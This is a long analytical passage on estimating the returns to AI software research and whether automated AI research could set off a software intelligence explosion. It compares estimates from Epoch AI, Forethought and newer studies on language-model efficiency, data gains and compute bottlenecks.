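Author counts could be wrong in either direction. For a chess program, a researcher could count only the people who work on leading chess engines or everyone who works on game-playing programs. Erdil and colleagues point out that in a new field the narrow count often grows much faster because it starts from fewer people, which lowers the estimate of *r*. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, note that leaving out neighbouring fields distorts the estimate unless those fields grow at the same rate as the ones included.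 The Stockfish estimate has this problem too. The engine's biggest jump came from a neural network, a technique that researchers outside computer chess had spent decades developing, and the number of Fishtest runs doesn't include their work.

The number of tests is also an imperfect proxy for thinking because each test requires computing time as well as an idea. The Stockfish estimate therefore partly reflects the return to computation. A million AI programmers could write far more patches than people do, but they could not test them all on a fixed stock of computers.

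The five estimates also don't cover how efficiently AI systems do research, which the feedback loop depends on. In the simple model, *A* is the amount of research that AI systems can do with a given amount of computation, so it depends on how much computation they need to run. The vision estimate concerns the computation needed for training, and the reinforcement learning estimate concerns the amount of experience needed. Chan and colleagues write that nobody knows how similar the returns are for training and for running AI systems. The estimates for Stockfish, SAT solvers and linear programming do concern the computation needed to run software, but those programs do no AI research.

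Even within one field, efficiency gains depend on the problem. A new algorithm may improve efficiency much more on large problems than on small ones, and SAT solvers have improved much faster on some formulas than on others. An average doubling time leaves out these differences, which could matter if AI research consists mostly of problems on which progress has been slow.

Epoch AI gives the most weight to Stockfish because its data are the best. It argues that if AI research resembles work on chess engines, the estimate of 0.83 is weak evidence against an intelligence explosion. That resemblance is a large assumption, so the best-measured estimate is not necessarily the most relevant. Stockfish's developers pursue a single goal, winning at chess, and can test each patch by playing games. AI researchers pursue many goals, and the value of some of their ideas becomes clear only in very large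 training runs. Returns in AI research could be lower because good ideas are harder to recognise, or higher because there are many more kinds of improvement to look for.

Computing power grew throughout the periods these studies cover. Chan and colleagues expect this to make the estimates of *r* too high for a world with a fixed stock of chips.

### What Epoch and Google DeepMind concluded

Epoch AI considered it "very plausible" in 2024 that the returns to software research exceed one, but concluded that the data were consistent with an explosion driven by software alone, not strong evidence for one. Apart from the wide intervals, its main reason was that hardware and software had historically improved at similar rates. Better hardware may have let researchers explore more complex ideas, so software progress could slow once hardware stopped improving. Epoch AI saw a stronger case for acceleration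 if AI automated research while the computing power available to run it kept growing.

Two years later, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) used data on recent AI progress to estimate whether AI could sustain an acceleration with fixed computing power and human labour. Tadepalli found that efficiency progress was "on the knife-edge" of what this would require. Its rate accounted for 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all the other quantities in his model combined.

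Google DeepMind had meanwhile used the 2024 estimates in its safety planning. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out the company's approach to preventing severe harm from advanced AI. They derive the same threshold of one, cite the Stockfish estimate and the four medians, and repeat Epoch AI's warnings about experiments and fixed computing power. From this they conclude that returns high enough for hyperbolic growth are plausible and that "we should be prepared for this eventuality". They also rely on economic growth models and on surveys in which AI researchers gave a median probability of 20 per cent to explosive growth within two years of machines outperforming people at every task.

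Their conclusion is compatible with Epoch AI's because it needs less evidence. A forecaster who predicts an explosion needs good reason to think that *r* is above one, whereas a safety team only needs to be unable to rule it out, and an interval from 0.53 to 1.12 is enough. Shah and colleagues infer that if progress accelerated, people might have very little time to notice and respond to new dangers, so the company may have to hand a growing share of safety work to AI systems.

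## Forethought's estimate and its adjustments

Forethought went further than Epoch and tried to judge how likely an explosion is. In its March 2025 report, Eth and Davidson started from Epoch's estimate for image recognition and adjusted it for differences between the research Epoch measured and automated research on a fixed stock of chips. Their best guess for *r* was about 0.5 to 2. In a follow-up paper for Forethought in August 2025, Davidson and Houlden quantified each adjustment and got a median of 1.2. Some of the adjustments are based on measurements and others on judgement, and removing a single one can move the result across the threshold.

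### Why image recognition comes first

Forethought starts from 1.4, Epoch AI's median estimate for computer vision, which has a 90 per cent interval from 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch gave more weight to its estimate for Stockfish, a chess engine, but Forethought prefers computer vision because it is closer to the leading edge of AI than chess engines, logic solvers or the data needs of reinforcement learning.

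Language models would be closer still. Forethought gives them the most weight when it estimates how fast AI software improves, because they are the most likely basis for automated researchers. For the *r* of language models, it had only a preliminary internal analysis from Epoch, which suggested a value at least as high as the one for vision. The August paper doesn't adjust for this, on the grounds that the adjustment would be speculative and probably minor.

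Forethought's figure is for training efficiency, but the loop depends on running efficiency. To justify using it, Forethought cites measurements by OpenAI. The computation needed to run image recognition systems at a given performance fell 18-fold between 2012 and 2017, so efficiency doubled every 15 months. The computation needed to train them fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, a doubling every 16 months. If training and running efficiency improve at the same rate, an *r* estimated from one should hold for the other.

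For language models this is less certain. DeepMind researchers found in 2022 that developers get the best performance by increasing model size and the amount of data in equal proportion as training computation grows. Suppose a new method gives the same performance from a model half the size. Running the model then takes half as much computation, but training it takes a quarter as much, because each piece of data takes half the computation and the model needs half as many pieces. If all progress were of this kind, the returns for running would be half the returns for training, and 1.4 would become 0.7. Other methods, such as storing a model's numbers less precisely, reduce only the computation needed to run it. Forethought judges that the different kinds of progress will roughly balance out.

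### Methods applied after training

Epoch's figure covers only improvements in training. Developers also improve a model after its main training by training it briefly on selected examples (fine-tuning), writing better prompts, or building programs around it. These gains multiply with those from training, so if better training doubles efficiency and better prompting doubles it again, efficiency rises fourfold. Forethought allows for these gains by increasing *r* by up to a factor of two. The full factor of two would be right if these methods yielded as many doublings a year as better training does.

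The main evidence is a 2023 study of post-training methods, which found that a single innovation often improves a language model as much as a fivefold increase in training computation would, and occasionally as much as a hundredfold increase would. These figures are the sizes of individual gains, but *r* depends on how often gains arrive. Epoch estimates that training efficiency for language models doubles about every eight months, so better training delivers a fivefold gain, or 2.3 doublings, in about 19 months. To double *r*, developers would need another fivefold gain from post-training methods in the same time. The gains would also have to add up and help with AI research generally, but the study measured them in particular domains.

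Prices give some indication of the rate of progress. According to an informal analysis that Forethought cites, the cost of running a language model of a given quality has halved about every 3.6 months since November 2021. Part of that fall comes from cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins, so Forethought chooses a doubling time of six months for both training and running, midway between eight months and about four. Moving from eight months to six raises the rate of progress by a third, which supports an adjustment well below two. The August paper uses 1.45, because the gains from improving an unchanged model may run out quickly.

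Applying even a modest factor means assuming that research effort grew no faster in post-training of language models than in computer vision. Post-training is a young field, and its workforce has probably grown faster. Counting the extra progress without the extra growth in effort makes *r* too high.

### Gains in capability

Efficiency studies leave out new abilities. Forethought argues that most of AI's economic importance over the past decade came from new abilities, and very little from old abilities becoming cheaper. It concedes that the comparison is somewhat unfair, because some of the new abilities came from using more hardware. To account for the gains that efficiency studies miss, it again adjusts its estimate by perhaps a factor of two.

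In August, Forethought put the question more exactly. If training becomes twice as efficient and a developer uses this to train a better model, how many doublings of the number of AI researchers would be equally useful? Small-scale machine learning experiments suggest about 1.7 doublings, and studies of how productivity varies between people suggest about 2.5. Forethought trusts the experiments more and chooses 2. Neither kind of evidence comes from AI systems doing AI research.

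The factor of two already includes the lower cost of running a model. Under the DeepMind scaling rule, doubling training efficiency cuts the cost of running a model of unchanged ability by a factor of the square root of two, or half a doubling. The other one and a half doublings reflect the value of greater ability. Someone who thought greater ability added nothing would therefore have to halve the 1.4.

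The two upward adjustments may also count some progress twice, because reinforcement learning from human feedback, Forethought's example of a capability gain, is also a post-training method. Forethought warns against the related mistake of counting all of a gain in training efficiency both as a saving in compute and as greater ability. Applying both factors in full would raise the estimate from 1.4 to 5.6. Forethought's range at this stage is about 1 to 4, so Forethought assumes the full increase is unlikely.

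### Fixed hardware

Forethought gives two reasons why a fixed stock of chips could lower the returns to research. First, researchers would no longer get additional chips on which to run more experiments. Second, they would lose a source of easy discoveries. Each increase in hardware had let them look for algorithms that work only at the new scale, where nobody had searched before.

To allow for both, Forethought halves its range to about 0.5 to 2. It expects the lower end if progress requires large experiments, and the upper end if methods that need little compute, such as prompting, can achieve a lot. The halving is a judgement, and Forethought calls the matter an open question. It suggests examining whether past advances, such as the transformer architecture behind today's language models, depended on growth in hardware.

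The August paper separates the two effects. For experiments, Forethought lowers *r* from 4 to 3. The reduction is small because Forethought thinks the most important experiments use about as much computing power as training a leading model. Leading models have grown along with the supply of chips, so researchers have never been able to run many more experiments of that size, and past progress cannot have come from running more of them. This argument supports a small reduction, but not the specific figure of 3.

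Forethought bases its adjustment for the loss of new scales on OpenAI's image recognition study, which tracked the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. That measure largely excludes algorithms that help only on bigger computers. The study found a doubling time of 16 months, against nine months in Epoch's analysis. Multiplying the upwardly adjusted estimate of 3 by 9/16 gives 1.7. The ratio may partly reflect other differences, because the studies used different methods and Epoch's ran three years longer. It may also lower the estimate slightly too much, because the hardware needed for a fixed level of performance shrinks over time, and software for truly fixed hardware might improve slightly faster. Applying the same ratio to the original 1.4, without the upward adjustments, gives an *r* of 0.8.

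Ho and Whitfill make a larger reduction, by a factor of about three, for the shortage of computing power. That would turn Forethought's range of 1 to 4 into roughly 0.3 to 1.3, most of which is below the threshold.

### Why the returns should fall over time

Besides the physical limits of the chips, Forethought gives a statistical reason to expect *r* to decline. Returns diminish faster in most fields than they have in software, so software may come to resemble the average field as it matures.

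The last adjustment in the August paper accounts for the decline in *r* between 2025 and full automation. Forethought assumes that software can improve tenfold about ten times before it reaches its limits, and that *r* falls by the same amount each time until it reaches zero. Since *r* starts at 1.7, it falls by 0.17 with each tenfold improvement. Forethought allows for three such improvements by 2030, which lowers *r* by about 0.5 to the final median of 1.2. The data don't support a linear decline over other patterns. Returns could also stay high for a long time and collapse near the limit, or fall early and then level off.

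If *r* declines as software improves, an explosion is more likely the sooner full automation arrives. On the August figures, *r* falls to one after a little more than four tenfold improvements, which would be in the early 2030s at the assumed pace. AI systems that took over all the research after that would start below the threshold. The date matters only as a proxy for how much software has already improved. A developer who reached full automation mainly by buying chips would have more easy improvements left than one who reached it through better algorithms. Forethought points out that partial automation would leave fewer, because systems that speed up research before full automation will already have found many of them.

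### Removing one adjustment at a time

The August figures show how much each step matters. The table lists the fall in returns by 2030 as a 30 per cent reduction, based on Forethought's own figures.

| Adjustments included | Resulting *r* |
|---|---|
| All | 1.2 |
| All except capability gains | 0.6 |
| All except post-training methods | 0.8 |
| All except fewer experiments | 1.6 |
| All except the loss of new hardware scales | 2.1 |
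| All except the fall in returns by 2030 | 1.7 |

Removing either upward adjustment lowers the median below one. The median also falls below one, to 0.8, if the two adjustments overlap completely and together only double *r*. The downward adjustments together reduce *r* by 70 per cent, and the final figure is close to the original 1.4 only because the large upward and downward corrections nearly cancel.

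The cruder March estimate needs smaller upward adjustments for *r* to reach one, because it has only one downward step. Halving 1.4 gives 0.7, so the upward adjustments would need to raise *r* by a combined 43 per cent. A single doubling would return it to 1.4. If Ho and Whitfill's reduction replaced the halving, the upward adjustments would have to more than double *r* to bring it to one.

The starting value matters as much as any adjustment, and choosing a different one of Epoch's five fields is enough to change the answer. If Forethought had started with Stockfish's 0.83, the August factors would have led to about 0.7. These factors don't transfer cleanly to chess, because the Stockfish figure already concerns the compute needed to run a program and needs no conversion from training.

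### Algorithms in general and computer chips

Forethought checked its estimate against evidence from outside AI, using Sherry and Thompson's *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (2021), a survey of algorithms of all kinds. For problems with a billion data points, the median family of algorithms became 28 per cent more efficient each year, while the number of programmers grew by about 7 per cent a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an *r* of about 4.

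Programmers are a poor stand-in for the people who invent algorithms, most of whom do research. But even if the number of inventors had grown twice as fast as the number of programmers, *r* would still be 2. For *r* to fall to one, the number of inventors would have had to grow by 28 per cent every year for decades.

Using a median is a more serious weakness. Forethought notes that close to half of the algorithm families saw almost no improvement, about a quarter doubled in efficiency every one to three years, and another quarter doubled in less than a year. The median family improved by 28 per cent a year, doubling in efficiency every 2.8 years, which makes it among the slowest of those that improved at all. If slightly more families had stagnated, the median improvement would have been nearly zero, and so would *r*. The survey therefore supports high returns for some kinds of algorithm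 and returns near zero for others, and AI research could resemble either.

Forethought's other outside comparison is with computer chips, where it put the returns at 5 to 7. This is weak evidence about AI software, because chip research drew on growing budgets and ever better factories, and the loop discussed here has neither. The US economy as a whole, with an *r* of about 0.25, would be an equally legitimate comparison. These cases differ so widely that they are compatible with almost any value for AI, so the estimate for AI has to rest on data from AI.

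### How confident Forethought is, and where Epoch differs

Forethought considers an explosion "at least decently likely" if the stock of chips stays fixed after full automation and society does not intervene, but says "we can't be confident either way". In a footnote it puts the probability between 30 and 60 per cent, though it is reluctant to give a number that readers might fix on. This matches its range for *r*, 0.5 to 2, whose ends are equally far from one as ratios. The report's summary sounds more confident because it describes the historical record, in which software probably did improve faster than research effort grew, before the correction for fixed hardware.

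The August paper gives a probability of about 60 per cent that progress at least begins by accelerating. This follows almost directly from its median estimate for *r*, which is 1.2. Forethought set the bounds at a third of the median and three times the median, or 0.4 and 3.6, and treated every doubling within that range as equally likely. About 58 per cent of that distribution lies above one, the threshold for acceleration. Without the post-training adjustment, the median would be 0.8, which is below the threshold, but with an equally wide range the probability would still be about 40 per cent.

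A probability between 30 and 60 per cent is compatible with Epoch AI's conclusion that the data allow an explosion but are not strong evidence for one. Forethought and Epoch AI both think acceleration is more likely if the supply of chips keeps growing.

Forethought adds four sources of evidence: the studies of post-training methods, the survey of algorithms, the chip data, and an early indication from Epoch that returns for language models are no lower than for vision. Only the post-training studies change the estimate, and they do not establish how large the adjustment should be. The calculation of the range does not use the survey or the chip data, and Epoch's preliminary analysis changed none of the numbers.

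The other differences are matters of judgement. Epoch AI prefers the field with the best data, while Forethought prefers the one most like modern AI. Epoch AI warns that a threshold of one may mean little for measures of training efficiency. Forethought accepts these measures as a rough indicator, then raises its estimate to account for capability. Epoch AI also warns that software's dependence on hardware "could block" an explosion altogether. If software needed better hardware to advance, no value of *r* estimated from the past would matter. Forethought only lowers its estimate of the returns to account for this dependence, which assumes that AI researchers could find ways to manage with the chips they have.

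Some of the remaining disagreement is about how long an explosion would last. Forethought reports that Barnett and Erdil (a co-author of Epoch's estimates) doubted in 2025 that an explosion could continue beyond a tenfold improvement in algorithms. Forethought expects several tenfold improvements. But in its median guess, *r* starts at 1.2 and falls, so progress speeds up at first and begins to slow once training efficiency has improved by a few factors of ten.

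## What newer data on language models imply for the returns

Forethought based its estimate of *r* on image recognition, but researchers have since published several estimates of how quickly the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance falls. Dividing those rates by the growth rate of research effort gives values of *r* from well below one to above two. Much of the spread comes from disagreement about what counts as software progress.

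### When the ratio of growth rates is reliable

Taking logarithms of the Jones law and differentiating shows how fast the growth rate of *A* itself changes, in proportional terms:

change in the growth rate of *A* = λ × growth rate of *R* − β × growth rate of *A*

On a steady path the left side is zero, so the growth rate of *A* divided by the growth rate of *R* equals λ/β, which is *r*. These are continuous growth rates, so a quantity that triples every year has a growth rate of ln 3, or about 1.1.

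If progress is speeding up or slowing down, the ratio is wrong by a definite amount. With *s* for the left side of the equation,

measured ratio = *r* − *s* / (β × growth rate of *R*)

Accelerating progress therefore makes the ratio too low, and slowing progress makes it too high. Suppose that λ and β are both 0.5, so *r* is one, and that research effort triples every year. If the growth rate of *A* is rising by 10 per cent a year, the ratio is 0.83 instead of one. Progress accelerates in this way after effort starts to grow faster, because software growth takes time to catch up. In this example, the growth rate takes about 15 months to close half of a small gap between its current and steady values.

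In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) looked for a change in the rate of progress among models from 2012 to 2023. They compared progress before and after each year from 2016 to 2020. Progress was faster in the later period every time, but the difference was pronounced only for 2017. They found no strong evidence of a drastic speed-up, though they had too little data to detect a modest one. A constant rate of progress is therefore a reasonable approximation for those years, but a worse one for 2025 and 2026, when AI systems began to do part of the research.

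### Estimates of yearly progress

The published rates measure training efficiency. A rate of 3x a year means developers need a third as much compute to train a model to the same level one year later.

The 3x figure comes from Ho and colleagues, who studied the errors 231 language models made in predicting standard collections of text. These errors fall along a known curve as models and training sets grow. They assumed that better software acts like extra model size and extra data, each growing by a fixed percentage a year, and found the percentages that best fitted the models' errors. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given error halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. The estimate covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text.

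The 2024 study assumes that all developers have equally good software at any given date. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho, a lead author of the study, calls this assumption clearly false. He credits the economist Parker Whitfill with showing that it could bias the result in either direction, and that true growth might be as much as nine times slower.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) gets about 3.5x by a different method. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found that the length of software tasks AI agents complete half the time doubled every seven months between 2019 and 2025. The paper combines this trend with the growth of compute in a model where experiments are the only input to algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues treat the result as covering all of training, while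 Ho classes it as mostly pre-training. Because the model leaves out additional thinking as an input, it rules out a software intelligence explosion by assumption, so it can be used to estimate the rate of progress but not to test whether an explosion would happen.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI, places results from different tests on one scale of capability. Their main method gives an estimate that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about 6x a year, with intervals ranging from 2x to 50x across families of models. As a check, the researchers also looked for later models that matched earlier ones with less compute. This gave a median of about 10x a year and a range from 2x to 400x, but they consider the method quite unreliable. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of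 the training compute, which would imply a gain of 244 million times if it continued for a year.

Aaron Scher, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimated the rate of what he calls catch-up progress, which is how quickly the training compute needed to match an existing model's capability falls. Ho reports Scher's median as 16x a year and his overall guess as 20x, with an 80 per cent interval from 2x to 200x. Catching up can be easier than advancing because developers can use distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. In an early example, DistilBERT kept 97 per cent of the performance of its larger "teacher" model with 3 per cent of the training compute. That figure omits the compute used to train the teacher, which DistilBERT depended on. High catch-up rates matter for competition between developers, but they are weak evidence of how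 fast the most capable systems could improve themselves.

Ho's best guess for all stages of training is 10x a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2x to 50x. This is a judgement, and he expects he might give a different number on another day. One reason for a high figure is that most studies barely capture post-training, for which few developers publish their compute. Ho cites an estimate that the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, brought a gain of about 10x on some tests. But developers may train models to do well on the tests themselves, which would overstate progress. One of Ho's simpler comparisons gives a lower rate of 2x to 5x a year. It is based on a small open model that OpenAI released in 2025, which used about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020 but did much better on a broad test of knowledge.

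The agreement among several sources on 3x to 4x is weaker than it looks. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists the 2024 study alongside a guess of about 4x by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and a study of open models that separated falling prices from falling hardware costs and got about 3x. These figures are based on text-prediction errors, an executive's impression and market prices, respectively, so there was no particular reason to expect them to match.

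### Growth in research effort

For the growth in people, Cunningham and colleagues cite Epoch AI's data on AI companies, according to which total staff at leading laboratories grew by a factor of 2 to 3 a year between 2023 and 2025. A separate estimate for OpenAI and Anthropic between 2022 and 2024 gives the same range. Total staff includes people who do no research, so the number of researchers may have grown faster or more slowly.

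Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that the world's stock of AI computing capacity grew about 3.3x a year. A newer figure from Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, from November 2026, is 2.6x over a year. Both figures cover all AI chips, including those used to serve customers.

Cunningham and colleagues combine the growth of people and computing into one rate by weighting each input by its share of research spending. This is correct if companies spend their money where it helps most. Both inputs roughly triple every year, so research effort does too, and the unknown weights hardly matter.

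Two other inputs could change the answer. Developers buy training data from outside firms, which measures of staff and chips leave out. They have also begun to use their own AI systems to write research code. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Nobody outside the company knows how much of its spending this represents. If it were 5 per cent, and total compute kept tripling each year, research effort would have grown at a rate about 42 per cent higher during the surge, and a 3x gain in software would imply a ratio of 0.70 instead of one. But the ratio understates *r* most when effort surges suddenly. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this problem by using growth rates from before the surge for both software and effort.

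Each value in the table is the logarithm of a yearly gain divided by the logarithm of yearly growth in effort. These values are calculated from the published rates and are not themselves published estimates of *r*.

| Yearly gain in training efficiency | *r* if effort doubles each year | *r* if effort triples each year | *r* if effort grows 3.3x each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x (low) | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
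| 6x (middle) | 2.6 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 10x (high) | 3.3 | 2.1 | 1.9 |

If effort triples, Ho's interval from 2x to 50x corresponds to an *r* between 0.6 and 3.6. He writes that replacing the older 3x with 10x should raise estimates of *r* several-fold, but they only about double, because *r* depends on logarithms. The increase is smaller still if the 10x rate is recent and effort has also been growing faster. Like the estimate for image recognition, all these values concern only training efficiency.

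### Gains that depend on scale

At a rate of 10x a year, training should have become about a million times as efficient between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years apart. Ho points out that this is odd, because their designs are not very different. One possible explanation is that a few old inventions became more valuable as developers used more compute.

For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues removed modern improvements from a small transformer and measured how much extra compute it then needed to reach the same error. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the tested changes since the LSTM, the standard network before the transformer, together reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying their separate savings gives 21.7, so treating the improvements as independent overstates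 progress. Including published estimates for the improvements they did not test raises the total to about 76x between 2012 and 2023. The trend estimated by Ho and colleagues implies 22,000x over a similar period.

The researchers then trained LSTMs and transformers of different sizes. For each design, error falls as a power of training compute, down to a floor that no model can get below. The exponent is 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the modern transformer. These exponents imply that the transformer's advantage grows as compute to the power 0.28, so it almost doubles with each tenfold increase in compute. A transformer stripped of most later improvements has nearly the same exponent as a modern one, so those improvements help about equally at every scale.

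The total gain is 3,360x when extrapolated to the compute that notable models typically used in 2023, which was well below that of the largest runs. The switch to transformers and the 2022 discovery of a better balance between model size and data account for 88 per cent of this gain on a logarithmic scale. Cunningham and colleagues summarise the findings as progress of 1.5x a year at small scale and 2.5x at the frontier. In a later revision, Gundlach and colleagues give 2.1x for the frontier, by which they mean the trend among notable models.

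The frontier figure is uncertain because the experiments used far less compute than the runs it applies to. If the gap between the two exponents were up to a quarter smaller or larger, the total could range from 485x to 35,860x, even with the curves fixed to the measured results. LSTMs might also do better with more careful tuning, which few researchers have attempted at scale.

If the finding is right, growth in compute can be mistaken for the invention of better methods. For example, a series of ever larger transformers might all use the same methods, including one later improvement that doubles efficiency. Their efficiency relative to LSTMs grows by about 63 per cent a year, because the gap widens with scale, while their efficiency relative to ordinary transformers stays at 2x. A researcher who credits the 63 per cent to research effort will overestimate *r*.

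On a fixed stock of chips, that source of growth disappears. Dividing the logarithm of the small-scale rate, 1.5x, by the logarithm of a tripling of effort gives an *r* of 0.37, and the frontier rate of 2.5x gives 0.83. The small-scale rate is 56 per cent lower in logarithmic terms, somewhat more than the 44 per cent reduction Forethought applied for the loss of new hardware scales. But the small-scale rate is not necessarily the right one for a large fixed stock. A developer who already had a huge data centre and then invented something like the transformer would get the large-scale gain at once, though the gain would not grow further after that.

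New inventions of this kind may also be hard to find without more compute, because they can look unimpressive in small tests. In Cunningham and colleagues' model of the worst case, better algorithms help only up to a limit set by the amount of training compute. However much automated researchers improved the algorithms, capability would stop rising at that limit until someone built more chips.

They also give a reason for doubting that case. Developers expected their computing budgets to grow, so they had little incentive to look for methods that get more out of a fixed budget. Automated researchers with a fixed stock of chips would look for those methods, as academic laboratories with small budgets already do to some extent. Ho suspects such methods are hard to find, since otherwise someone would probably have found them. After reviewing the evidence, he considers a software intelligence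 explosion less likely than he did before, although he still gives about a 15 per cent chance to a 100,000-fold software improvement within a year.

### Gains from better data

Scale cannot explain all of the progress. Ho notes that models improved over the year before his essay without much growth in training compute, and he thinks better data are a more plausible cause. Ho and colleagues had warned earlier that their method cannot separate the effects of better data from those of better use of the same data.

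Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues from experience in the field that few recent algorithmic changes had a large effect. The main exceptions he names are reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, and an added stage of training between pre-training and post-training. Both depend heavily on data. Developers have also moved from raw web pages to filtered text and text written by other models. Ho reports that OpenAI and Anthropic each spend billions of dollars on data and that Surge AI, a data supplier, had revenue of over $1 billion, which is consistent with Millidge's argument.

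Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the argument directly. They took a published model recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models with combinations of the two, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. At the largest budget, newer data reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and newer recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Efficiency improved by 1.57x a year from data and recipes together, and by 1.24x a year from recipes alone. If research effort tripled each year, these rates imply an *r* of 0.41 and 0.2, respectively.

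Those low values come from very small models. The largest runs used about a millionth of the compute of leading models in 2024, and they left out post-training, synthetic data and new sources of text. Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering matters most for small models, which have little capacity to waste on poor text. They also think that better recipes helped mainly by keeping very large training runs from failing, which would not show up in a comparison of small runs. The experiment is therefore good evidence that data matter, but it gives little indication of how large *r* is at the frontier.

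Whether data gains would continue after full automation depends on whether automated researchers can produce the data. Much of the past work consisted of trying different filters and checking which text produced the better model. Ryan Greenblatt, whom Patel and Han quote, points out that automated researchers could run such tests. But most of the datasets in the experiment were selected from the same archive of web pages, and the gains from selecting from a fixed archive are limited.

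Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect better filtering to be a one-time boost and see more room for growth in post-training data. An important kind is the reinforcement learning environment, a set of tasks with a way of scoring a model's attempts. AI systems could help design these environments, and if they could do it without people, an explosion might need much less additional compute. Millidge is sceptical because developers still pay experts to demonstrate skills and build tasks one by one, which is slow and expensive. Until that changes, expert labour is an outside input that doesn't grow with the software level. A value of *r* estimated from past progress would then partly reflect gains that AI systems could not reproduce on their own.

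## Compute for experiments as a second input

Researchers test most of their ideas about AI by training models and comparing them, which takes computing power as well as thought. How much each contributes hardly matters when the number of researchers and the computing power both triple every year, but it matters a great deal when the stock of chips is fixed, because better software multiplies the number of AI systems doing research without adding chips for their experiments.

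### Two inputs in one equation

Economists have a standard way to combine two inputs, which they developed for workers and machines. With cognitive labour *L* (thinking by people or AI systems) and experiment compute *K*, it gives research effort as

*R* = (α · *K*^ρ + (1 − α) · *L*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

If we set *K* and *L* to one today, *R* is also one. The weight α, which lies between zero and one, is then today's elasticity of effort with respect to compute, and 1 − α is the elasticity with respect to labour.

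The exponent ρ determines how well one input can replace the other. If ρ is above zero, enough researchers can make up for any shortage of compute. If ρ is below zero, the inputs limit each other. Adding researchers without adding compute then helps less and less, because they run out of experiments to learn from.

The borderline case, ρ = 0, is called Cobb-Douglas. The equation becomes *R* = *K*^α · *L*^(1−α), so every doubling of labour multiplies effort by the same factor, however scarce compute has become. If α = 0.5, that factor is 1.41.

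Many studies report the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), instead of ρ. If compute becomes one per cent cheaper relative to labour, a company that minimises its costs uses σ per cent more compute per worker. The inputs can replace each other if σ is above one and limit each other if it is below one.

### The threshold when compute is fixed

After full automation, *L* rises in proportion to the software level *A*, while *K* stays fixed. One per cent more labour raises effort by *s* per cent, where

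*s* = (1 − α) · *L*^ρ / (α · *K*^ρ + (1 − α) · *L*^ρ)

In the Jones law, a one per cent improvement in software therefore adds λ*s* per cent to the growth rate through the larger workforce, and takes away β per cent because improvements get harder to find. Progress accelerates if λ*s* is larger than β, or in other words if *r* is larger than 1/*s*. Written out, the condition is

*r* > 1 + (α / (1 − α)) · (*K*/*L*)^ρ

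Here *r* is the return to labour and compute together. In the Cobb-Douglas case, the last factor is always one and the threshold is 1/(1 − *p*), where *p* (also written α) is the share of effort that comes from compute. The threshold is 1.67 if *p* is 0.4 and 3 if *p* is two-thirds. If compute contributes nothing, *p* is zero and the threshold is one, as in the simple model.

For other values of ρ the threshold moves as the workforce grows. The table shows this with α at 0.5.

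| ρ | Threshold at the start | Threshold after labour grows 1,000-fold | Effort after labour grows 1,000-fold | Ceiling on effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 1.02 | 323 | none |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 32 | none |
| −0.1 | 2 | 3 | 18 | 1,024 |
| −0.2 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 2 | 17 | 4.9 | 5.7 |

The ceiling exists because *L*^ρ shrinks towards zero as *L* grows when ρ is negative. Effort then approaches α^(1/ρ) · *K*, which for a ρ of −0.4 is about six times today's level. A higher *r* doesn't raise this ceiling, because *r* only describes how much software improves for a given effort. Moving chips from running AI researchers to running experiments would raise it, but only once. A company that already used half its chips for experiments could at most double it.

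Once effort levels off, software improves as it would with a team of constant size, and each doubling takes longer than the last. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) conclude that with σ below one, an explosion could happen only if improvements got easier to find as software got better. In that case, a fixed team of human researchers could set off an explosion without automation, which they consider fairly implausible.

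When ρ is positive, the threshold starts above one and eventually falls to one. With ρ at 0.6, α at 0.5 and *r* at 1.2, progress would slow down until the AI workforce had grown about 15-fold, then speed up. An early slowdown would therefore not prove that the feedback loop is too weak to accelerate progress later.

Even recent models often leave out compute for experiments. Tadepalli counts only the compute that runs automated researchers and states that his model does not cover shortages of compute for experiments. An explosion occurs in 49 per cent of his simulations, but they leave out any slowdown in research from such shortages.

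### The estimate from manufacturing

When Epoch AI raised this objection in 2025, it knew of no good estimate of how well thinking can replace experiments in AI research. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* instead used Oberfield and Raval's 2014 estimate for labour and capital in US manufacturing, a σ of 0.7, which corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. Epoch AI wrote that if AI research were similar, an explosion driven by software alone would fizzle out before software had become ten times as efficient.

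Epoch AI did not show how it got this figure, but the threshold formula gives a similar one. With ρ at −0.4 and α at 0.5, progress never accelerates if *r* is below 2. If *r* is between 2 and 3.5, acceleration stops before the workforce grows tenfold.

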